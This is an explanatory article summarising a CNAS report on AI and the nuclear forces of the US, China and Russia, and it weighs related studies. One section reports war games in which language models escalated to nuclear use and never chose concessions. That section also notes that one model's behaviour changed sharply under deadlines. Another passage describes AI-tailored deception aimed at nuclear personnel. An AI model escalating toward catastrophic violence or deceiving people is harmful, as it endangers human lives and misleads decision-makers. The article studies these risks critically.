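# "Averting AI Armageddon": the CNAS report on AI, nuclear weapons and US–China–Russia rivalry

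## The report and the three-way nuclear rivalry behind it

*Averting AI Armageddon* is a report on the connections between artificial intelligence and the nuclear forces of the United States, China and Russia. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on February 13, 2025. It uses the term "AI-nuclear nexus" for the area where military uses of AI and nuclear weapons affect each other. Its intended readers are foreign policy and national security generalists, who may know very little about missiles or machine learning.

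Three of the four authors work at CNAS: Jacob Stokes on the Indo-Pacific, and Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker on transatlantic security. The fourth, Colin Kahl, is at Stanford University. He served as undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, as CNAS noted in its introduction to a podcast about the report, *Averting AI Armageddon with Colin Kahl and Jacob Stokes* (2025).

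"Averting AI Armageddon" draws on existing work on nuclear strategy, military AI and the three countries rather than on new experiments, so its claims are about as strong as that work. The report belongs to a CNAS series on American competition with China and Russia in military AI. Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene wrote an earlier volume on China (2023), and Samuel Bendett wrote one on Russia (2024).

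"Averting AI Armageddon" has six parts. The first covers trends in AI and its military uses, and the second covers three areas where AI affects nuclear risk (command systems, the nuclear balance, and the mixing of conventional with nuclear forces). The third covers what makes a given use more or less dangerous. The last three cover the US, Chinese and Russian programs, the diplomatic and military constraints on dealing with Beijing and Moscow, and recommendations for Washington.

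### What deterrence depends on

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making its likely losses exceed its likely gains. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. That threat works only if a country has second-strike capability, meaning enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to strike back with them. This is why countries hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks.

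Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. It can fail even if nobody wants a war. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a standard case. A single missile that carries several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. In a crisis, leaders who fear an attack on their silos may come under pressure to fire first, because they could lose many of their best weapons if they wait.

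The last piece is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. A country with a thousand well-hidden warheads still couldn't launch a second strike if the order never reached them. A false alarm travelling through the same network could also start a war by mistake. Most of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons starts with NC3 but extends beyond it.

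### From two nuclear powers to three

The report's premise is that a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia is turning into one with three major powers. CNAS worded this in two ways on the same day. In the report's executive summary the two-power order "has given way" to a more volatile three-power one; in the press release, *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), it "has started to give way". The warhead counts favor the second wording. These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026:

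| | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while retired ones await dismantling. All of these figures are outside estimates, and they became harder to make in February 2026 with the expiry of New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged such data. In March 2026, the commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above the SIPRI figure. In July, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put China's at about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. Their number differs slightly from SIPRI's even though the two teams overlap, which is a fair indication of how rough the estimates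 are.

China's nuclear arsenal is clearly growing. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, so it has more than doubled in seven years. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for such missiles than the United States or Russia, though this comparison does not count warheads.

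How far China's arsenal will grow is much less certain. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Reaching 1,000 from 620 would take between 75 and 95 new warheads a year, compared with an average of under 50 since 2019 and an estimated 20 in 2025. Growth would therefore have to accelerate markedly, unless the Pentagon is counting differently. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Pentagon report's bolder forecast that China will likely match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. That would require a sixfold increase in about a decade to match today's American stockpile, or nearly a threefold increase to match only the warheads the United States has deployed. Zhang considers parity unattainable.

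Three nuclear rivals are harder to balance than two. Two can settle for rough equality, but if three have 1,500 warheads each, a cautious planner in any one of them will worry about facing 3,000 should the other two act together. A US force big enough for both opponents also looks, from Beijing alone or from Moscow alone, like far more than deterrence requires, which gives each of them a reason to build. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, argues that the United States will have to plan for three-way deterrence for the first time in its history. Signals in a crisis also become harder to interpret. If Washington raises its alert level to warn Moscow, Chinese officers see the same bombers move and have to guess whom the warning is for.

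How much the combined size of its rivals' arsenals matters to a country depends on what its own weapons are for. A country that wants only to retaliate doesn't have to match that total, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. A country that plans counterforce strikes, which aim to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them, is in a worse position, because every new Chinese silo is another target and a warhead used on China can't be used on Russia. The United States does care about counterforce. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists better counterforce among the main things Washington wants from AI in nuclear operations.

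Some US officials and analysts think Beijing wants nuclear parity, the means to coerce its neighbors, or a force for limited nuclear war. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, disagrees. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union and stopped once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, which was then close to an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary and worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defenses could leave China unable to retaliate after a first strike. They decided the size of the new force in 2015 and 2016.

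If that is right, China would respond to more American counterforce capability by building more missiles. It would also have decided the size of its buildup years before the current boom in generative AI, which would make AI an added complication rather than the cause. Kristensen and Korda similarly interpret China's combination of early warning and a few deployed warheads as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. Even if both readings are correct, Beijing could later use the force to threaten other countries.

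### Four kinds of military AI

CNAS divides military AI into classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy. Each is already connected to nuclear forces or plausibly could be.

A classification model assigns each input to a category. For example, it might label a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher or a logging truck. McDonnell and colleagues cite identifying and tracking mobile targets as an example of what the United States could do with AI, not as a confirmed deployment.

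Analytic and predictive models use patterns in data to estimate what will happen, such as when an aircraft part will wear out. Saalman's (2026) SIPRI survey of open sources, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists maintenance of the B-52H, a bomber that carries nuclear cruise missiles, as one use.

Generative AI produces text, code or images. Saalman's example is the use of OpenAI's models at the US national laboratories, which the survey lists under stockpile management and security.

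Autonomy means a machine carries out a task in the physical world without step-by-step human direction. The United States has flown two aircraft with AI pilots, the XQ-58A Valkyrie drone and the X-62 VISTA test jet. Saalman counts both among systems that could operate alongside and support nuclear platforms.

None of these examples is anywhere near a launch decision. Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning clearly contributes to many NC3 systems, and that its main role is "assumed" to be in support work (predictive maintenance, training simulators, routine monitoring) rather than targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis. For the first claim they cite McDonnell and colleagues, whose study covers a reporting period that ended in February 2022. For the second they cite Saalman's survey. Their account is no more than a reasonable best guess about some of the most secret systems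 in the world.

### The American and Chinese programs

The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, missile submarines and B-2 bombers, and modernizing NC3. Much of this work is late. The Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its original cost, so the Minuteman III, which it was to replace in the mid-2030s, will stay in service until at least 2050. The US Navy estimates that the first Columbia-class submarine will arrive about 17 months late.

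American automation in this field dates to the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment used the world's first computer network to combine radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct fighters and missiles toward them. McDonnell and colleagues trace two aims from that era to the present: more decision time for leaders and better counterforce. A rival would be reassured if an American president had more time to decide, but not if the American military could find its mobile launchers. Public statements have been cautious. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and wanted AI nearly everywhere in the department, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area that gave him pause.

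China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, but that may be changing. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, though Kristensen and Korda found no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. China is also building the means to launch on warning, or fire while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then confirm the detection. Beijing repeated in a November 2025 white paper that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

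Saalman found reports of Chinese military AI in the guidance of the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, in radars and early-warning platforms, and in drones such as the GJ-11. These reports come largely from technical journals, media and industry, since the government publishes little about its command system. The use of AI in Chinese nuclear command is still an inference, and Saalman writes only that AI "would ostensibly" help the missile force sift data and pass on information faster.

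### Russia and Perimeter

Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, with the Yars missile and Borei-class submarines among the new ones. But its flagship project, the Sarmat heavy missile, is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches, one of which damaged the launch site in 2025. Sanctions, weak industry and the demands of the war in Ukraine all seem to have contributed to these problems. Russia is also continuing more exotic projects, and in October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometers.

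Public information about Russia's use of AI in its nuclear forces is older and sparser than information about the United States and China. Saalman's survey leaves Russia out. McDonnell and colleagues describe Russian work on AI and autonomy for early warning, command systems, air and missile defense, and some of the unusual strike weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. They found that Russia was motivated by the familiar fear that American improvements will endanger its second strike. They also found that Russian military writers were wary of the hype around AI and insisted that humans must stay involved in nuclear operations.

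The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is hard to reconcile with that. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike wiped out the leadership. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it works, citing Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. Officials must first switch it on during a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detects them, it tries to contact political and military leaders. If nobody answers, the conditions for retaliation are met.

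Accounts differ on the next step, which is the most important. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Perimeter bypasses every layer of command and leaves the choice to one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, similarly describes it as automatically passing launch authority to a lower-level official. In this version, Perimeter automatically detects an attack, checks whether the leadership is alive, and transfers authority, but a person still decides whether to fire. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* instead describes a machine apparently designed to launch Moscow's whole remaining arsenal by itself.

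The version with a human in the bunker has better support because it traces back to someone who worked on the system. But the accounts that repeat it are not all independent, since ABC News and the Center both drew on Nicholas Thompson's reporting for *Wired*. In 2023, McDonnell and colleagues still treated Perimeter's workings as an open question. These accounts describe sensors and fixed rules, not machine learning. Whether Russia has since added machine learning is unknown.

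In a passage of Thompson's article reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and a second source, Zheleznyakov, explain that Perimeter was also built to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who sees a possible attack on the radar, and who believes that retaliation is certain whatever happens, can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

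## Three ways AI can affect nuclear risk

Perimeter automates part of a country's own nuclear command, which is where people usually expect AI to create risk. CNAS also names the nuclear balance, which AI could upset by helping a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. The third area is entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, sensors or networks, so that a conventional attack can threaten nuclear forces or appear to threaten them.

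The three differ in who owns the AI and what they want from it. With NC3, a country's own AI might mislead it. With the nuclear balance, a rival uses AI because it wants, or seems to want, the ability to destroy that country's nuclear weapons. With entanglement, a rival uses AI to try to win a conventional war and hits something nuclear in the process.

CNAS calls the middle category "structural elements of the nuclear balance" in the report and "broader challenges to strategic stability" in its press release. The second label is too broad, because false alarms and entanglement also threaten strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), uses nearly the same division and a clearer label for this category, "the nuclear balance and second-strike credibility".

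### From warning to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows an imagined Russian attack through the American system. The first sign would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine. Ground radars would then try to detect the missile itself. The system requires both because sensors that rely on different physics are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

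Officers would next hold conferences over secure lines, first to assess the warning and then, if it seemed credible, to go through the options with the president. The president would confirm his identity with a code card and choose a strike plan. The Pentagon's command center would send that choice as a short encrypted message by several routes, and crews would check that it was genuine before acting. All of this would have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes if the incoming missile were intercontinental, or within a few minutes if it were fired from a nearby submarine.

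According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, early-warning systems already use rule-based AI, in which programmers specify what a launch and its trajectory look like and the system passes any match to human operators to validate. A machine-learning system would instead learn the pattern from examples. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train the system on simulated ones.

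AI also helps to combine sensor data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for air and missile attack, uses a system called Pathfinder to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems and nobody at NORAD saw all of it together. Officers must still decide how much to trust each source, and Hays asks how they should weigh lower-quality data from large new satellite networks that have not passed the strict certification required for nuclear use.

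Proposals for AI advice are further from use. Hays describes software that would work like a very fast war game, simulating how an enemy might react to each American option and suggesting options that the staff had missed. Su and colleagues are doubtful because there have been too few nuclear crises to train such a system. Its developers would have to rely on large language models, which several studies and war games have found can push decisions toward escalation.

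At the last step, AI could reroute an order around jammed links or look for signs of tampering. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it might accidentally cut key decision-makers out of the conversation.

The United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical points of this chain, according to Hays, but its official language has changed. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. In 2025, US Strategic Command told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human in the loop for everything critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system can take it. However, a person can approve every action and still be relying on inaccurate information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence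 and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the command system may give leaders false confidence in their information.

The missile's flight time limits the total time for a response, so AI can give leaders more or less time to decide only by changing how people divide that total. For example, if 25 minutes pass between detection and impact, and officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning and 5 to send the order, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If AI halves the assessment time, the president has 16. Hays and Horowitz both see this as a real possible benefit.

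But the president might not get those four minutes. Commanders could use them to make the whole decision earlier, for instance by acting on the satellites' warning before the radars have confirmed it. They would be especially tempted to do this if they thought the enemy's system was faster than theirs. A promise to "accelerate" decisions could mean giving the president more time or deciding sooner, so the procedures for using the saved time will matter at least as much as the software.

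### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI can also endanger a country's deterrent without involving its command system. Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Radar hardly penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound does travel through it, but the ocean is noisy and distorts the signal, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

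AI would help detect submarines by combining weak clues, such as a faint sound, a small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, or a trace of a wake in a satellite's radar image. None of these would be convincing alone, but several at the same place and time might be. Horowitz adds that a country could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and watch for submarines heading to the open ocean.

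Trucks that carry missiles are an easier target. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so software could learn from plenty of photographs to spot them in satellite images, far faster than human analysts can. Speed matters because a launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometers of its last known position after half an hour, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometers. After ten minutes the circle is only about 310 square kilometers. An attacker would have to cover the circle with warheads, and would need far fewer to cover a ninth of the area. But the delay includes the attacking missile's flight time, which better image analysis can't shorten.

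Finding most of the weapons may not be enough. If a country has 10 submarines at sea and a rival has a 90 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all 10 is about 35 percent, assuming the detections are independent. At 99 percent per submarine, the chance rises to about 90 percent. That still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one submarine escapes detection, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival would also have to sink all the submarines at about the same time.

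However, the assumption of independence is questionable. Suppose the rival invents a way to detect wakes from space that has a 90 percent chance of working, and that it works on either every submarine or none. The chance of locating any one submarine is the same as before, but the chance of locating all 10 rises from 35 percent to 90 percent. The chance of locating none is 10 percent, whereas it would be practically zero if the detections were independent. A single breakthrough could therefore damage deterrence much more than a steady improvement in sensors, though one countermeasure could also defeat it, perhaps without the attacker noticing.

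Countries can react before such a breakthrough happens. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues cite, argued for putting American missiles on trucks because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have described a similar worry in China and Russia about those countries' mobile launchers.

A worried country can build more silos, submarines and launchers so that more of them survive. It can also plan to launch on warning, but a false warning could then lead it to launch, so fear about the nuclear balance becomes a problem for NC3. So far this is more a prediction than an observed effect of AI. Su and colleagues write that nobody has yet linked AI directly to current moves toward launching on warning. If Zhang is right about when China chose the size of its buildup, AI did not cause the buildup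 either.

AI might also make a second strike more secure. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines, which could stay out for months, might reassure a country with few nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself. But uncrewed systems have nobody on board to notice a mistake, and most governments want tighter control over their nuclear weapons than these systems allow.

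### Can AI undo the second strike?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks and silos almost simultaneously, with no chance to rehearse against the real targets. The defender can create doubt cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving the real ones faster, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Horowitz adds that underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, so making submarines easy to find would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

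Attacking the command system instead might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the government has been destroyed. Missile defense could in principle stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but decoys cost much less than interceptors.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still see dangers in AI. Their argument assumes that the defender has time to adapt, which hasn't always been true. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. If AI improves faster than countries can respond, similar periods of vulnerability could recur. These would be hard to detect from outside if the advance were in software, since a country can get better at analyzing its existing satellite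 images without launching anything new. Adapting has its own dangers, because trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and giving junior officers authority to launch might also cause some.

Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter a weapon that the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender would have to outspend the attacker ten to one. By the mid-2030s, AI could take over most of the engineering and paperwork in weapons production and cut the leading country's costs to a tenth, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

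The leader could then afford systems that are now out of reach. Radar satellites could watch all the oceans for submarine wakes, laser satellites could look for submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the surviving missiles. Washington is already working on parts of this, with its Golden Dome missile defense and a radar constellation whose first satellite is due in 2028. The rival could build more silos, but each might cost it more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

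Pimpale's numbers don't support this conclusion. Pimpale reverses the ratio by having the interceptor's price fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold cut in the forecast would only bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. Research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale does give reasons to expect some savings there. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its components cost a few thousand.

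The two sides disagree mainly about whether a country behind in AI can afford to keep its weapons hidden. Pimpale's list of the defender's options includes a bigger arsenal, sabotage of the leader's AI and a treaty, but omits netting, decoys and jamming, which are the cheapest options and the ones Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on most. Unless AI can reliably see through these, deterrence will probably survive a moderate gap in AI capability. It might not survive a very large gap that opened within months, because even cheap countermeasures take time to put in place.

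An older dispute is about how successful a first strike has to be. Many academics hold that anything short of complete success is useless, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. US policy has long leaned toward "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the example with 10 submarines, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being detected, the chance that no more than one escapes is about 74 percent, roughly double the chance that none does. An attacker willing to accept one surviving submarine might therefore be tempted to strike much earlier, and a defender who suspects this has reason to worry long before a perfect strike is possible.

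### A conventional war that reaches nuclear systems

Entanglement can put nuclear forces in danger even when nobody is trying to attack them. Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific, and China uses AI to rank American targets by how much each contributes to the fighting. An Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellite, which carries orders to American ships and aircraft, ranks near the top, so China disables it with a cyberattack.

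The same satellites are certified to carry nuclear orders, although Hays notes that the United States mostly uses them for conventional communications. Beijing therefore considers its move conventional, but Washington has lost a link to its nuclear forces in the middle of a war. Because a nuclear first strike might begin this way, the president disperses the bombers as a precaution. This could look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike, and some Chinese officers will want to disperse their own launchers or fire first.

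Nuclear escalation could also start with an American attack. China probably collects and analyzes its early-warning data at joint theater command posts, according to Su and colleagues. If the United States struck one of these posts with missiles to disrupt China's conventional forces, it might also leave Beijing less able to see a nuclear attack coming. The DF-26 poses a similar problem, because software can recognize its launcher in an image but can't detect whether the missile on it has a nuclear warhead.

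Human planners could make all of these mistakes without AI, but AI produces longer lists of targets faster, leaving less time to check what else a satellite or bunker is used for. A ranking system can account for a target's nuclear role only if its designers know about that role, and governments keep such roles secret. Cyberattacks are even more ambiguous. An intruder who wants to read conventional messages may need the same access as one who wants to block a launch order, so a defender who finds the intrusion may assume the intruder is trying to block a launch.

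The prospect of faster conventional war could also change nuclear plans. A government that fears losing before it has time to think may adopt a policy of launching on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so AI may not change much. But he accepts that this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share a command system.

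### A strike that fits more than one category

In May 2025, during a short conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at several targets, including Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research center, report that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. They think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI to speed up its nuclear response.

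This was entanglement because a conventional missile landed near a nuclear command center. It is also an NC3 case if Pakistan responds by automating more of its warning system. Su and colleagues, however, discuss it under the nuclear balance. The AI in the missile may have been the least important part, because an equally fast missile without AI would have left Pakistan the same 30 to 45 seconds.

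AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* sorts the risks by mechanism instead, into arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. The Rawalpindi strike doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories either, since it involved both speed and a risk of miscalculation. The CNAS division is more useful for deciding what to do, because each category corresponds to a system that some government controls. India can choose to keep its missiles away from command centers, and Pakistan can choose how much of its warning system to automate. But anyone who studies the categories one at a time will miss cases in which a danger in one leads to a danger in another. For example, a country that fears for its submarines might decide to launch on warning.

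## Three factors that determine how dangerous a use is

NC3, the nuclear balance and entanglement each include both harmless and dangerous uses of AI. CNAS distinguishes them by three factors: the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The first two matter mainly because AI makes mistakes. The offense-defense balance would matter even if AI made none, since an AI that correctly located every submarine would be more dangerous than one that was often wrong.

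### Approving a launch and believing a warning

A rule that keeps a human in the loop at launch doesn't cover the earlier decision about whether an attack is happening.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why this matters. Just after midnight on September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning center near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch. They soon reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but his job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false, though he later said he had been only about 50 percent sure. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds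 for rocket engines.

If Petrov had reported the warning as real, people would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a false report. It isn't obvious how AI would have changed that night. A better system might have recognized the sunlight, but a worse one might have shown Petrov a convincing picture of an attack and given him less reason to doubt it. One officer's good guess also doesn't show that people usually catch such errors.

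People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, and AI systems are known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) treats a conventional attack, the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as an example of the danger of unverified AI assessments. The strike killed more than 150 people. Press reports have also blamed outdated intelligence and warnings that were ignored. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it is still unclear how much AI contributed.

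Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association that automated launch is a grave risk but relatively easy to ban. He worries more about everything that feeds into the launch decision. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and many intelligence and conventional systems pass information to them. Suppose a language model summarizes reports of Russian troop movements and leaves out that Moscow announced an exercise months ago. An analyst uses the summary in an assessment, another program uses the assessment to raise its estimate that an attack is coming, and the president sees only the estimate. The president still makes the decision, but does not know that a language model was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any generative AI used in producing assessments that support nuclear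 planning.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report that scientific advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, similarly worry that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". They add that a rival could target the humans directly. AI can sort through the data that phones and apps leave behind, identify people who work with nuclear weapons, and send each of them a tailored deception by private text or email. Their study draws on interviews with 32 experts, but it does not claim a consensus and did not measure the effect of such deception.

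None of this rules out AI in NC3. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire recalls that in 2021 a US commission recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. People often misstate this as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong" because he thinks AI has to be used throughout the system. He and Shanahan could both be right if officers had the time and means to check the AI's output, but they may have neither when a missile is 15 minutes away.

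### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders ever took advice from language models, how those models handle a crisis would matter a great deal. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this at King's College London with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, one player led a fictional nuclear power with more warheads and better technology, and the other led one with a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

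On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, which meant destroying the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model chose a nuclear option, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push its action one to three steps higher, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

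At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target, in 95 percent of the games. This table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

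The 95 percent is a share of games, not decisions, and one nuclear move was enough for a long game to count. AI Frontiers' description of language models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time" could therefore mislead readers. The figure may also be slightly too high, because Payne's scale puts a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a game could count even if a model only made the threat.

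Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. This is probably the most useful result for a military that wants to test an advice system before trusting it, because anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

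Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One briefing warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne had no human players for comparison, so people might have escalated under these rules too. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The tendency to escalate may well be real, but the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how often it would appear in an actual crisis. The three companies have also released newer models since.

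### Would any leader hand over the decision?

The article in AI Frontiers argues that the situation these studies examine won't arise, because political leaders wouldn't hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. Autocrats would be even less willing, it argues, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals found none about nuclear decisions. Militaries mostly want AI for finding moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear targets are usually large and planners have chosen them in advance.

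Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The disagreement is about their influence on leaders. A leader who trusts his own judgment over a machine's can still be misled if the machine has already shaped that judgment.

The Soviet system Perimeter is only a partial counterexample because, according to War on the Rocks, it passed launch authority to an officer rather than a machine. Leaders might also want automation to make their threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Even so, the objection is fairly convincing for ordinary launch decisions.

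AI Frontiers argues that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and speed. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but leaders seem to think that having 16 percent of a rival's AI capability would leave them helpless, so they race harder. They are also likely to misjudge how far ahead the rival is. In the 1950s Americans badly overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had, and AI capability can't be counted the way those weapons can.

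Speed matters because boost-glide missiles, which maneuver around sensors and defenses, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Infrared satellites could still detect their launch, so leaders would mainly lose early confirmation from ground radar. They would then have to trust the satellites alone or wait until the missile was very close.

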